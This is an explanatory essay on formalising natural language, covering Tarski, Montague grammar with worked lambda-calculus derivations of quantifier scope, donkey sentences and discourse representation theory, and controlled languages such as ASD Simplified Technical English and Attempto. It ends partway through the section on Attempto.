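# Language Models and the Formalisation of Natural Language

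## What does it mean to formalise a natural language?

To formalise a natural language such as English is to give it, or some part of it, exact rules for which expressions are well formed and what they mean. Logicians write such rules for the notations they invent, and programmers depend on them whenever a computer runs their code, but English developed without them. In the best-known attempt to supply them, the American logician Richard Montague wrote exact rules for small parts of English around 1970. Engineers instead created controlled languages, which are versions of ordinary languages restricted to a fixed grammar and vocabulary. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have renewed interest in the subject. Some people think these networks have learned a system of exact meaning from their training text. Others claim only that the networks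 can do the laborious work of translating ordinary sentences into formal notation.

Evaluating such claims requires a few concepts from logic, which are easiest to learn using a language small enough to write down in full.

### A very small formal language

A formal language consists of a stock of symbols, formation rules that settle which strings of symbols count as expressions, and an interpretation that assigns the expressions their meanings. Take the symbols 1, 2, 3, +, ×, = and a pair of brackets, with these formation rules:

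- 1, 2 and 3 are terms.
- If s and t are terms, then (s + t) and (s × t) are terms.
- If s and t are terms, then s = t is a sentence.

The interpretation follows the syntax clause by clause. The numerals stand for the numbers one, two and three. The term (s + t) stands for the sum of whatever s and t stand for, and (s × t) for their product. A sentence s = t is true if both sides stand for the same number, and false otherwise.

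That is the entire language. "(1 + 2) = 3" is a true sentence, "(1 + 1) = 3" is a false one, and ") = + 2" is not a sentence. The brackets prevent ambiguity. Without them, 1 + 2 × 3 could equal 9 or 7, depending on which operation is done first. Eight symbols and a few rules yield infinitely many sentences, and a machine can work out whether each one is true by evaluating it from the innermost brackets outwards.

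These rules are stipulated, so nobody can dispute them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), one can settle the syntax of an artificial language by checking what its designers laid down, but the syntax of a natural language such as English requires empirical investigation. Linguists have to test, for instance, whether "the book fell" forms a unit in a given sentence. It does in "the boy believed the book fell", and speakers accept "the book fell, the boy believed". In "the boy who put the note in the book fell", the same three words are adjacent but do not form a unit, and no speaker would move them to the front together.

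### Truth conditions, logical models and entailment

A person can understand "snow is white" without knowing whether it is true. That person knows the sentence's truth conditions, which are what the world must be like for it to be true. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski made this idea exact. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, Tarski (1944) wrote that "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. This is informative because the quoted words name a sentence, while the unquoted words describe the world. Tarski counted a definition of truth as adequate only if it implied an equivalence of this form for every sentence of the language. A language may have infinitely many sentences, so the definition cannot simply list these equivalences. Tarski instead began with the simplest expressions and added one clause for each way of building larger ones. For example, by the clause for "or",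 a pair of numbers satisfies "x > y or x = y" whenever it satisfies either half.

Logicians use logical models to compare different ways the world might be. A logical model is a set of objects, with relations among them, in which the sentences of a formal language are true or false. For example, a model might contain two students, Ann and Ben, two books, *Emma* and *Dracula*, and a relation recording who read which book. A model can represent an imagined situation as well as a real one.

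Entailment can then be defined precisely. Sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every logical model in which A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) gives a simple example. If "walks" stands for the set of individuals who walk, "sings" for the set of those who sing, and "walks and sings" for the overlap of the two sets, then everyone in the overlap also walks, whatever the logical model. So "John walks and sings" entails "John walks", and we can establish this without knowing anything about John.

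The example relies on the principle of compositionality, according to which the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. The arithmetic language obeys it too, since the value of (1 + 2) depends only on the values of 1 and 2 and on the clause for +. The main argument that natural languages obey it is that people understand sentences they have never met before, and that someone who understands a few sentences can usually understand others that recombine their parts. Opponents reply that these abilities are more limited than the argument assumes and may have other explanations. Theo Janssen and Wlodek Zadrozny also proved that any language can have a compositional semantics, provided one allows a strange enough syntax or strange enough meanings. Compositionality is therefore a serious constraint only when combined with other requirements, such as a syntax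 that linguists could defend on independent grounds.

### One sentence with two meanings

The sentence "Every student read a book" has two meanings, even though all its words are simple. On the any-book reading, each student read some book, perhaps a different one each. On the same-book reading, all the students read one particular book.

The difference comes from the quantifiers, words such as "every", "some" and "a" with which speakers indicate how many things they are talking about. First-order logic, the standard formal language of modern logic, has a sign for each: ∀x for "every object x is such that" and ∃y for "there is at least one object y such that". With → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", and leaving the past tense aside, the any-book reading is

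∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))

and the same-book reading is

∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y))).

The two formulas contain the same parts in a different order. In the any-book formula, ∃y lies within the scope of ∀x, the part of the formula that ∀x governs, so the book may vary with the student. In the same-book formula, ∃y comes first, so the book must be the same for every student. Linguists call this kind of ambiguity a scope ambiguity, and they call a formula that states a sentence's truth conditions the sentence's logical form.

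Suppose that Ann read only *Emma* and Ben read only *Dracula*. In that logical model the any-book formula is true and the same-book formula is false, so the readings differ in their truth conditions. If all the students read the same book, then each of them read a book, so the same-book reading entails the any-book reading. Some linguists have concluded that a grammar need only supply the weaker meaning and leave listeners to infer the stronger one when they know more. That works for this sentence but not for "Every woman loves one man", where neither reading entails the other if "one" means "exactly one". A general treatment of quantifiers therefore has to produce two logical forms for one string of words.

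### Why people wanted exact rules

The wish for such formulas is much older than linguistics. In *The True Method*, an essay probably from 1677, Leibniz asked why mathematicians could avoid error when metaphysicians and physicians could not. He answered that mathematicians run their tests on symbols instead of on things. They can multiply 1,677 by 365 on paper, without laying out 365 piles of 1,677 stones, and then check the result, 612,105, with a quick test such as casting out nines, which compares the sums of the digits. Leibniz reasoned that if people had symbols that expressed all thoughts as precisely as numerals express numbers, they could check an argument on any subject in the same way. To a doubter he would say, "Let us calculate, sir." This language of symbols would have no double meanings. He expected it to draw every conclusion that reasoning could reach from the facts at hand,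 but not to replace observation.

Leibniz never built it. Two centuries later the German mathematician Gottlob Frege built something narrower. He wanted to know how far arithmetic follows from logic alone, and for that he needed proofs without gaps. Frege reported in *Begriffsschrift* (1879) that the more complex the relations became, the less precisely he could express them in words, however clumsy the phrasing he accepted. He therefore devised a notation, the "concept script" of the title, which records only what matters for inference and in which "nothing is left to guessing" (§3). "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" and "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea" have the same content in it, because the same conclusions follow from both. The concept script also introduced a sign for generality, the ancestor of ∀, and with it the kind of logic in which the two formulas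 for the students are written.

Frege did not plan to formalise German. He compared his notation to a microscope and ordinary language to the eye. The microscope is sharper, but its sharpness makes it useless for everything else the eye can do. He thought Leibniz had underestimated the difficulties of creating a universal notation, and he advised temporarily restricting any problem too large to solve in general and advancing step by step. Later researchers did much the same with natural language by formalising a fragment, meaning a limited part of the language.

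### Five requirements

The hopes of Leibniz and Frege, together with the plain fact that English already has speakers, suggest five requirements for a formalisation of a natural language:

1. Explicit rules: people can read the rules that settle which expressions are well formed and what they mean.
2. Mechanical interpretation: a procedure that calls for no judgement leads from an expression to its meaning.
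3. Compositionality: the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine.
4. Coverage: the rules reach a large share of what people say and write.
5. Fidelity: the meanings that come out are the ones speakers actually have in mind.

The arithmetic language meets the first three criteria perfectly and has fidelity automatically, because its designer decided what its symbols mean. It has no coverage, since nobody could use it for everyday communication. With English, improving coverage and fidelity makes the other criteria harder to meet.

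Some context-dependence is relatively easy to formalise. "I conquered Gaul" is true when Caesar says it and false when Cicero does, although the words and their structure are the same. Philosophers therefore distinguish a sentence's standing meaning, which convention fixes, from its occasion meaning, which also depends on who is speaking, where and when. Formal rules can account for this by taking the speaker, place and time as extra inputs, a short list that a machine can usually fill in.

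When a teacher says at the end of term, "Every student read a book", she means the students in her class, and probably books from the course, but no word in her sentence picks out either group. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language*, the meaning of a sentence in a compositional language cannot depend directly on earlier conversation, the speaker's beliefs and intentions, or what is conspicuous nearby. Giving "student" a hidden slot for the relevant group keeps the rules compositional, but filling the slot takes a judgement about what the teacher had in mind, which a mechanical procedure was supposed to make unnecessary. Without the slot, the procedure produces a false claim about every student in the world, which the teacher never made.

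Fidelity also depends on how much of what a speaker conveys is part of the sentence's meaning. From "Some students read the book", most listeners infer that some did not, yet the sentence is still true if all of them did. Philosophers call such an inference a conversational implicature, and it does not follow from the meanings of the words and their arrangement. A formalisation that ignores implicatures misses part of what people communicate, but including them also requires a theory of conversation.

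A set of explicit rules becomes harder to read and check as it covers more of a language. The meaning of "kick the bucket" does not come from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket". Entering the whole phrase in the dictionary as if it were a single long word preserves compositionality. But English has thousands of idioms, as well as words like "bank" with several unrelated senses and phrases like "big dogs and cats", where the cats may or may not be big. Each one requires another entry or rule.

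### Tarski's doubt

Tarski thought that everyday language could not be treated exactly, for a more basic reason. He held that to specify the structure of a language, one must settle which expressions are meaningful, which of them are sentences, which terms are left undefined, and under what conditions one may assert a sentence. Nobody can do this for everyday language, because speakers do not know precisely which expressions are sentences.

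Tarski also had to deal with the paradox raised by the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true, because that is what it states. Tarski traced the contradiction to languages that contain names for their own sentences, apply the word "true" to those sentences, and keep the ordinary laws of logic. English appears to meet these conditions. He did not call English inconsistent, because he thought inconsistency had no exact meaning for a language without an exact structure. He only guessed that an exact language very close to English would be inconsistent. He avoided the contradiction by separating the language under discussion from a richer one, the meta-language, in which one discusses the first language and defines truth for it.

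Tarski thought a natural language could be formalised only approximately, by replacing it, or the portion of interest, with an exactly specified language that diverges from it "as little as possible". His objection counts against an exact theory of all of English at once, but a portion of English without the word "true" does not give rise to the paradox, and Tarski observed that the portions of everyday language used in science can usually do without such words. Montague, who saw no important theoretical difference between natural languages and those of logicians, later worked on portions of this kind.

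### What a language model computes

A large language model starts from no rules of grammar or meaning at all. It is a function that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of items. In the account by Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, the function first turns each token t of the text into a vector φ(t), a list of numbers, and then computes from these vectors the probability that the next token is v:

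P(v | t₁, …, tₙ) = q(v | φ(t₁), …, φ(tₙ); θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, a very large collection of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts the weights and the vectors so that the probabilities fit a very large body of existing text. After training, they stay fixed. To write a passage, the computer chooses a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The word "model" has a different sense here than in "logical model". A language model predicts tokens and has no set of objects in which sentences are true or false. Given "Every student read a", a well-trained language model assigns "book" a far higher probability than "of". The formula has no clause for "every" and does not refer to truth, and people disagree about whether the weights nonetheless amount to a formalisation of English.

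## How did Montague treat English as a formal language?

Tarski doubted that anyone could settle exactly which strings of everyday words are sentences. Richard Montague, who studied under him at Berkeley, shared that pessimism for most of his career. In a 1964 logic textbook, Montague and his colleague Don Kalish wrote that a systematic study of the "logic of ordinary English" would be "either extremely laborious or impossible", and that they would not find it rewarding anyway. Three years later, Montague told a symposium in Amsterdam that one could treat fragments of English as precisely as first-order logic, and in much the same way.

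Caponigro (2026), in *Richard Montague's Turn Towards Natural Language*, traced the change to a seminar that Montague taught in Amsterdam in early 1966. The class read *Word and Object* by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky described grammar as a finite system of exact rules that generates infinitely many sentences. Logicians had supposed that natural languages lacked such a system. But Chomsky had no account of truth or entailment, and Montague thought a theory of meaning had to begin with them.

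Montague set out his theory in three papers written before his death in March 1971. The first was *English as a Formal Language* (1970). *Universal grammar* (Montague, 1970) gave the general theory, and at its start Montague denied that any "important theoretical difference" separates natural languages from the ones that logicians invent. *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (Montague, 1973), which linguists call PTQ, applied the theory to sentences that philosophers had long found puzzling.

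Montague claimed that a single mathematical theory could describe the syntax and semantics of both natural and formal languages, and he presented such a theory in *Universal grammar*. He knew that nobody designed English, and his claim did not imply otherwise.

### A rule of meaning for every rule of grammar

The core of the theory is a strict version of compositionality. Suppose that F is a grammatical rule that joins two expressions a and b into a larger one. Then there must be an operation G on meanings that matches it. Writing ⟦a⟧ for the meaning of a, the requirement is

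⟦F(a, b)⟧ = G(⟦a⟧, ⟦b⟧).

In the arithmetic language of the previous section, the rule that forms (s + t) is paired with the operation of addition. Montague required the same kind of pairing for English, so every phrase the grammar builds on the way to a sentence has its own meaning, including phrases such as "every student" and "read a book".

Logicians before Montague would write down "Every logician is fallible" and beside it ∀x (Logician(x) → Fallible(x)), and the reader could see that the formula was right. But as Caponigro (2021) pointed out in *Richard Montague. The birth of a new passion*, they never gave a procedure that led from the sentence to the formula. They relied on their own command of English and logic. Many also blamed English for the mismatch between the two. "Every logician" is the subject of the sentence, but no part of the formula corresponds to it, so they concluded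 that grammar hides the real meaning. Montague set out to show that grammar is a reliable guide to meaning, provided that one has a rich enough stock of meanings for the parts of a sentence.

In PTQ, Montague first translated English into a formal language he called intensional logic, and then interpreted the formulas in logical models. The translation is a convenience. One can instead assign meanings to English directly, as he did in "English as a Formal Language", but the resulting definitions are very hard to read.

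### Types and lambda abstraction

Montague sorted meanings into types. There are two basic ones:

- e (for "entity") is the type of individuals, such as Ann or a copy of *Emma*.
- t (for "truth value") is the type of the two values true and false, which logicians write as 1 and 0.

All other types in the simple part of the system are function types. If a and b are types, then ⟨a, b⟩ is the type of functions that take something of type a and return something of type b. The verb "walks" has type ⟨e, t⟩, because it takes an individual and returns 1 if that individual walks and 0 otherwise. This function picks out the set of walkers, so one can think of the verb's meaning as either the function or the set.

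To name functions, Montague borrowed a notation from the logician Alonzo Church. The expression λx (x + 1) stands for the function that takes a number x and returns x + 1. To apply it to 2, one deletes λx and writes 2 in place of x:

[λx (x + 1)](2) = 2 + 1.

Logicians call forming such an expression lambda abstraction and the simplifying step lambda conversion. The step is mechanical, except that different variables with the same name must not be confused.

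The notation let Montague give a meaning to "every student", which does not stand for an individual. He let the phrase denote a function of type ⟨⟨e, t⟩, t⟩, which takes a property and returns 1 if every student has it. Some philosophers had proposed instead that "every pig" denotes a universal pig, and David Lewis asked in reply what colour this pig would be. Montague treated names in the same way as "every student", so that "John" denotes λP P(j), a function that takes a property P and returns 1 if John has it. "John" and "every student" can then occupy the same positions in a sentence and have meanings of the same type, although only "John" refers to a person.

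The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka objected that these functions on functions are much less realistic, philosophically and psychologically, than ordinary individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the function only describes what "every student" contributes to the truth value of any sentence containing it, and that nobody takes "Every student walks" to be about a function. That is a good reply for a theory of truth conditions, but it leaves open what goes on in a speaker's head.

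### Deriving the any-book reading

With these tools the test sentence needs five lexical entries, one for each word. As before, the derivation leaves the past tense aside.

| Word | Type | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| student | ⟨e, t⟩ | Student |
| book | ⟨e, t⟩ | Book |
| every | ⟨⟨e, t⟩, ⟨⟨e, t⟩, t⟩⟩ | λP λQ ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) |
| a | ⟨⟨e, t⟩, ⟨⟨e, t⟩, t⟩⟩ | λP λQ ∃y (P(y) ∧ Q(y)) |
| read | ⟨⟨⟨e, t⟩, t⟩, ⟨e, t⟩⟩ | λR λu R(λv Read(u, v)) |

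"Every" takes two properties, P and Q, and returns 1 if everything with P also has Q. "A" returns 1 if at least one thing has both. The entry for "read" is complicated because the verb must accept a phrase such as "a book" as its object. It takes the phrase's meaning R, then an individual u, and checks whether R holds of the property of being something that u read. The table modernises Montague slightly, since PTQ has no entries for "every" and "a" and introduces them through special grammatical rules.

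From here on, each step applies a function to its neighbour and simplifies.

1. "a book": [λP λQ ∃y (P(y) ∧ Q(y))](Book) = λQ ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Q(y))
2. "read a book": [λR λu R(λv Read(u, v))](λQ ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Q(y))) = λu [λQ ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Q(y))](λv Read(u, v))
3. Converting twice more: λu ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(u, y))
4. "every student": [λP λQ ∀x (P(x) → Q(x))](Student) = λQ ∀x (Student(x) → Q(x))
5. "Every student read a book": [λQ ∀x (Student(x) → Q(x))](λu ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(u, y))) = ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))

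Line 5 is the any-book formula. Line 3 gives the meaning of "read a book" by itself, which is the property of having read at least one book. In the earlier logical model, where Ann read only *Emma* and Ben only *Dracula*, this property, as a function, returns 1 for both students, so "every student" applied to it also returns 1.

### The extra step for the same-book reading

No word in the sentence is ambiguous, and linguists have no independent reason to divide it into phrases in two ways. Montague therefore located the ambiguity in the order in which the rules build the sentence. For the same-book reading, the grammar begins with a placeholder, which he wrote as "him" with a subscript number. The placeholder's meaning, λP P(x₁), has the same form as a name's, except that the variable x₁ does not yet stand for any particular person or thing.

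1. "read him₁": [λR λu R(λv Read(u, v))](λP P(x₁)) = λu Read(u, x₁)
2. "every student read him₁": [λQ ∀x (Student(x) → Q(x))](λu Read(u, x₁)) = ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, x₁))
3. Abstracting over the placeholder: λx₁ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, x₁))
4. Applying "a book": [λQ ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Q(y))](λx₁ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, x₁))) = ∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y)))

Steps 3 and 4 are the semantic part of what Montague called a quantifying-in rule. The grammatical part replaces "him₁" with "a book", which yields the same string of words as before. Line 3 expresses the property of being something that every student read. Nothing has that property in the logical model with Ann and Ben, so "a book" returns 0 and the sentence is false on this reading.

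Many linguists disliked the rule because it depends on an artificial pronoun that no English speaker utters. The philosopher Francis Jeffry Pelletier complained that such devices had no motivation except to preserve compositionality. Defenders replied that Montague assigned meanings to derivations, not to strings or the phrases a grammarian would mark in them, and that two derivations can produce the same string. This reply shows that the system is consistent, but not that English has the rule.

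Zimmermann (2022), in *On PTQ*, showed that because the rule is unrestricted, it also produces readings that no speaker finds. From "A woman such that every man loves her loves him", the PTQ grammar can derive the meaning that for every man there is a woman whom he loves and who loves him back. Later theorists spent much effort on limiting quantifier scope.

Montague's kind of semantics helped linguists describe where words such as "ever" and "yet" may occur, which they had long failed to do without it. "No man ever walks" is fine, for example, but "Some man ever walks" is odd. In 1980 William Ladusaw proposed a condition based on meaning. Roughly, "ever" must fall within the scope of an expression that licenses inferences from a larger set to a smaller one. "No man walks" entails "No father walks", so "no" qualifies, while "some" does not. Researchers have since refined the condition, but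 it would hardly have occurred to anyone who did not treat "no man" as having a meaning of its own.

### "John seeks a unicorn"

"John finds a unicorn" entails that a unicorn exists. "John seeks a unicorn" has the same grammatical form, but it entails this only on the reading where John is after one particular unicorn, not on the reading where any unicorn would do.

Sets of individuals are not enough to explain the meaning of "seek". The sets of unicorns and centaurs are both empty, so if the meaning of "seek" depended only on those sets, anyone who sought a unicorn would also seek a centaur. Montague therefore distinguished an expression's extension from its intension. The extension is what the expression picks out in the actual world, such as a truth value for a sentence or a set for a noun. The intension is a function that gives the extension in every possible world at every moment. A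 possible world is one complete way things might have been. "Unicorn" and "centaur" have the same extension in the actual world but different intensions, since some possible worlds have unicorns and no centaurs. In the notation of types, ⟨s, a⟩ is the type of intensions of things of type a, where s stands for "sense", after a similar notion of Frege's.

"Seek" then relates John to an intension. With ^ as the sign for "the intension of", the two readings are

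Seek(j, ^λQ ∃y (Unicorn(y) ∧ Q(y)))

∃y (Unicorn(y) ∧ Seek(j, ^λP P(y))).

In the upper formula, the quantifier stays inside the object of the search, so the formula does not imply that unicorns exist. The quantifying-in rule produces the lower formula from "John seeks him₁", and this formula is false if there are no unicorns. The rule therefore separates these two readings just as it separated the two readings of the test sentence.

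Quine had handled such cases by giving "look for" two unrelated meanings. According to Caponigro, Montague objected that this would multiply ambiguities without limit. "Seek", "want", "hunt" and many other verbs work the same way, and he did not see how anyone could learn a language with infinitely many basic predicates.

To keep the grammar uniform, Montague gave every transitive verb the complicated type that "seek" requires, a policy that the linguist Barbara Partee described as "generalizing to the worst case". Under this policy alone, "John finds a unicorn" would not entail that unicorns exist either. Montague restored the entailment with meaning postulates, which are formulas that a logical model must make true to be admitted. One of them requires finding to be a relation between individuals. The entry for "read" in the table above has a postulate of this kind built in, and semanticists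 now generally prefer to write entries that way.

Intensions also deal with a puzzle that Montague credited to Partee. "The temperature is ninety" and "The temperature rises" do not together imply that ninety rises. If "the temperature" contributes a function from moments to numbers, "rises" can concern the whole function while "is ninety" concerns only its present value.

Intensions are too coarse for some purposes. "Woodchuck" and "groundhog" name the same species, so they have the same extension in every possible world and hence the same intension. The theory therefore predicts that anyone who believes Phil is a groundhog also believes he is a woodchuck, but someone who has never heard the word "woodchuck" can believe the first without the second. Montague knew his framework could make finer distinctions, but he thought it most elegant to let logically equivalent sentences replace each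 other.

### Fake lawyers and big fleas

Adjectives raise a similar difficulty, because not all of them work by intersecting sets. An Italian lawyer is in both the set of Italians and the set of lawyers. A fake lawyer, however, is not in the set of lawyers, and a big flea is a flea but is not in the set of big things.

Following unpublished work by his student Hans Kamp and by Terence Parsons, Montague treated an adjective as a function that takes the intension of a noun and returns a new set. "Fake" applied to "lawyer" may return people who are not lawyers. A big flea need not be a big animal, because "big" may return different sets of individuals when applied to "flea" and to "animal". Montague's own example of the first pattern was "every alleged murderer is a murderer", which should not be a logical truth, and in his system it is not.

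Unfortunately, Montague's theory does not make "every tall murderer is a murderer" a logical truth. It allows an adjective to be any function of the right type, so some logical models contain tall murderers who have murdered nobody. Montague admitted that this looks strange and indicated that extra conditions on particular adjectives would repair it. Throughout his work, he used types general enough for the hardest cases, so the behaviour of the easy cases has to be specified word by word.

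### From Montague's rules to Heim and Kratzer's

Partee, a former student of Chomsky's who was teaching at the same university as Montague, did the most to bring his work to linguists. Linguists kept his central ideas and changed much of the rest. Many students now learn the version in Irene Heim and Angelika Kratzer's textbook *Semantics in Generative Grammar* (1998).

Montague had paired each grammatical rule with its own rule of meaning. In Heim and Kratzer's system, types determine most of how meanings combine. When two neighbouring parts of a sentence have types ⟨a, b⟩ and a, the function applies to its argument, whatever the construction. Heim and Kratzer also simplified the meaning of transitive verbs to a relation between individuals. "Read" must then take an individual as its object, and "a book" does not denote one. The grammar therefore moves "a book" to a higher position in an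 abstract tree, leaving behind a trace that works much like "him₁". The phrase that ends up highest has the widest scope. Linguists call this tree the sentence's Logical Form, with capital letters, which is not quite the same as "logical form" in the sense of a formula. The trace thus replaced Montague's odd pronoun with an ordinary part of Chomskyan syntax, where linguists could look for independent evidence of movement.

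Semanticists in Montague's time normally published a complete fragment, with every rule of grammar and meaning written out. Today they mostly state exact rules only for the meaning of a single phenomenon. Partee and Pauline Jacobson have both criticised this habit, with some reason, because two analyses that each work alone may not work together in one grammar.

### The farmer and the donkey

One type of sentence forced a deeper change. It is "Every farmer who owns a donkey beats it", which the philosopher Peter Geach had discussed in 1962. If "a" means ∃, as in the table, a direct translation is

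∀x ((Farmer(x) ∧ ∃y (Donkey(y) ∧ Own(x, y))) → Beat(x, y)).

The last y, which translates "it", lies outside the scope of ∃y and refers to nothing in particular. Widening the scope of ∃y does not help. If ∃y goes to the very front, the sentence concerns one donkey. If it goes just after ∀x, the formula becomes far too weak:

∀x ∃y ((Farmer(x) ∧ Donkey(y) ∧ Own(x, y)) → Beat(x, y)).

An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so for each farmer it is enough that there is some object, a tree perhaps, that is not a donkey he owns. The truth conditions that speakers seem to have in mind are

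∀x ∀y ((Farmer(x) ∧ Donkey(y) ∧ Own(x, y)) → Beat(x, y)).

But here "a donkey" is translated as the universal quantifier ∀, and no compositional rule in PTQ produces that translation. Parsons reports a legend that Montague refused to recognise this reading of the sentence at all.

Kamp in 1981 and Heim in 1982 solved the problem independently by giving up the assumption that "a" is a quantifier. In Kamp's discourse representation theory a listener builds up a structure that consists of a list of discourse referents, which are markers for the things under discussion, and a list of conditions on them. "A donkey" just adds a marker y and the condition that y is a donkey. For the farmer sentence the result is a pair of such structures:

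[x, y : farmer(x), donkey(y), x owns y] ⇒ [ : x beats y]

The pair is true if every way of matching x and y to individuals that satisfies the conditions on the left also satisfies those on the right. The surrounding structure therefore gives "a donkey" the force of "every". A simple sentence has no arrow, and its structure is true if there is at least one way of satisfying it, so "A student read a book" still means that some student read some book.

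Discourse representation theory also handles sequences of sentences, such as "A student read a book. She enjoyed it." Montague translates the first sentence into a finished formula, whose quantifiers cannot bind the pronouns in the second. Marcus Kracht's *Compositionality in Montague Grammar* identifies this as the weakness that discourse representation theory targets. In Kamp's version, the second sentence adds the condition "x enjoyed y" to a structure that is still open.

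Montague's system could do without the formulas between English and its interpretation, but Kamp's theory needed its intermediate structures. Some semanticists thought that this gave up compositionality. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof responded around 1990 with a revised logic in which a quantifier in one formula can govern variables in later ones, and others have recast Kamp's theory to fit Montague's framework. Montague's general approach could therefore be extended beyond single sentences, though PTQ itself was limited to them.

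### Where the approach stops

Within his fragments, Montague met three of the five requirements about as well as anyone has. His rules are explicit, applying them needs no judgement, and the whole is compositional. But the fragments' coverage is limited. He deliberately made the one in PTQ "as simple and restricted as it can be" while still including the puzzles about quantification and reference that interested him. Its determiners are "every", "the" and "a". It has no plurals, and it uses circumlocutions such as "a man such that he loves her" in place of real relative clauses. Partee found pages in his files that record failed attempts to include plurals and a larger class of quantifiers.

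The fragment in *Universal grammar* includes all the common count nouns and intransitive verbs of English, apart from a few overlaps between word classes, so vocabulary was not what limited it. Montague could include so many words because the theory specifies almost nothing about each one. He put the words of each class in alphabetical order and translated the nth word as the nth constant of the right type. "Student" becomes one numbered symbol and "book" another. The theory requires only that each constant denote something of type ⟨e, t⟩, or its intensional counterpart.

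The derivation above shows exactly what "every" and "a" contribute to the meaning of "Every student read a book", and it would work the same way for "Every volcano married a spoon". The theory accounts for the entailment from "John walks and sings" to "John walks", but not for the one from "Ann is a student" to "Ann is a person". Adding the postulate ∀x (Student(x) → Person(x)) would cover the second, but English would need a great many such postulates, and the theory has no procedure for producing them. Researchers have since tried replacing constants such as Student with vectors calculated from large bodies of text, while keeping Montague's way of combining meanings.

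The remaining gap in Montague's account is context. In *Universal grammar* a meaning is a function of a possible world and a "context of use". As an illustration, Montague took a context to be a pair of people, the speaker and the person addressed. "I am hungry", as Jones says it to Smith, then entails "thou art hungry", as Smith says it to Jones on the same occasion. The account is exact, but it depends on someone having already supplied the pair. For features of context that are harder to list, Montague wrote only of the "remaining relevant features". The theory offers no way to find out what these are in a given conversation, such as which students the teacher in the earlier example had in mind, or to choose between the readings it generates.

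### A division of labour

Most semanticists do not regard these gaps as failures. Zimmermann describes the omission of word meanings as a "design feature" of the approach. A semantic theory in this tradition specifies a family of logical models, all of them legitimate. The objects that count as wolves in one model may count as sheep in another, but the models share a structure that determines which sentences entail which. Montague defined the aim of semantics as explaining entailment and truth under a given interpretation. He could do this without identifying the correct interpretation.

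This relies on the earlier point that one can understand "snow is white" without knowing whether it is true. Finding out who the students are and what they read takes observation, and a zoologist can settle what distinguishes a wolf from a sheep. We can explain how "every" works without knowing either answer. Montague followed the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in assigning context to pragmatics, the study of how people use language. Later attempts to explain what speakers do with sentences beyond stating facts have had to include much more than linguistic meaning, such as the perspectives of the people talking.

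The defence is convincing for "every" and "a", whose meanings are almost entirely structural, but weaker for other words. Zimmermann notes that some of the permitted logical models contain only one individual, so "Some man is not Bill" is always false in them. One can exclude such models one at a time, but he sees no general way to exclude them all without fixing a single intended interpretation, which would mean abandoning the method. Heim and Kratzer in effect did so, and stated their meanings in terms of actual people and things. Zimmermann similarly argues that giving "seek" a type and no further analysis leaves its meaning incomplete, and does not show that it has no simpler parts.

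Formal semanticists and language-model researchers were still disputing in 2026 who should do the half of the work that Montague's approach does not cover. A linguist can leave it to other fields, but an engineer who wants a computer to act on an instruction needs it done, including deciding which of two formulas the writer meant.

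## What do controlled languages gain by restricting what may be said?

In the more exact controlled languages, everyone agrees beforehand that a sentence stands for only one formula, so an engineer doesn't have to guess which formula the writer meant. Montague looked for rules to fit sentences that English speakers already use. The designer of a controlled language instead sets the rules and asks writers to follow them, which shifts some of the work of being exact from the theorist to the writer.

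In *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, Kuhn (2015) found 100 controlled languages based on English, the oldest from 1930. He counts a language as controlled if somebody designed it by restricting the words, grammar or meanings of one natural language, while keeping enough of that language for its speakers to understand the result. Esperanto doesn't qualify because it draws on several languages, and logical notation doesn't qualify because untrained people cannot read it.

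In practice, people have built one family of controlled languages for human readers and another for machines. By Kuhn's count, 45 of the languages aim to make texts easier to understand, 54 aim to make formal notation look like natural language, and only three have both aims. Twenty-two aim to make translation cheaper, and most of these also aim to make texts easier to understand.

### A smaller English for mechanics

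Basic English, which the British writer C. K. Ogden presented in 1930 for international communication, has 850 root words and only 18 verbs. A writer must use "put in" instead of "insert". Four decades later the machinery maker Caterpillar adapted the idea for its service manuals. It had more than 20,000 publications for readers who spoke over 50 languages. Instead of translating everything, Caterpillar hoped to teach its mechanics a restricted English in 30 lessons. The vocabulary had 800 to 1,000 words with one meaning each, so "right" could only mean the opposite of "left".

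Aerospace companies use ASD Simplified Technical English. ASD, the European aerospace and defence association that owns the standard, says it began with a request from airlines, 80% of which came from outside the English-speaking countries. The current version, Issue 9 of January 2025, has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, each with one meaning and one part of speech. The dictionary also lists about 1,200 words to avoid, with suggested replacements. Companies may add their own technical nouns and verbs.

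TechScribe's *ASD Simplified Technical English* gives some examples of these restrictions. "Follow" means only "come after", so a manual has to tell mechanics to "obey" the safety instructions, not "follow" them. A descriptive sentence may have no more than 25 words, and "we have received" becomes "we received".

Rules of this sort remove much of the ambiguity of single words. They do not settle the scope of quantifiers, so "Every student read a book" would keep both its readings. A mechanic can usually tell from the job at hand what a sentence must mean, but a computer program cannot unless somebody supplies the necessary knowledge.

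### Attempto's rules

Controlled languages for machines include Logical English, which Robert Kowalski and colleagues have proposed for law and education, and the language of Naproche, a system that checks mathematical proofs. Attempto Controlled English has inspired more later languages than any other recent controlled language. Researchers at the University of Zurich first presented it in 1996 for writing software specifications, and a program translates every text written in it into first-order logic.

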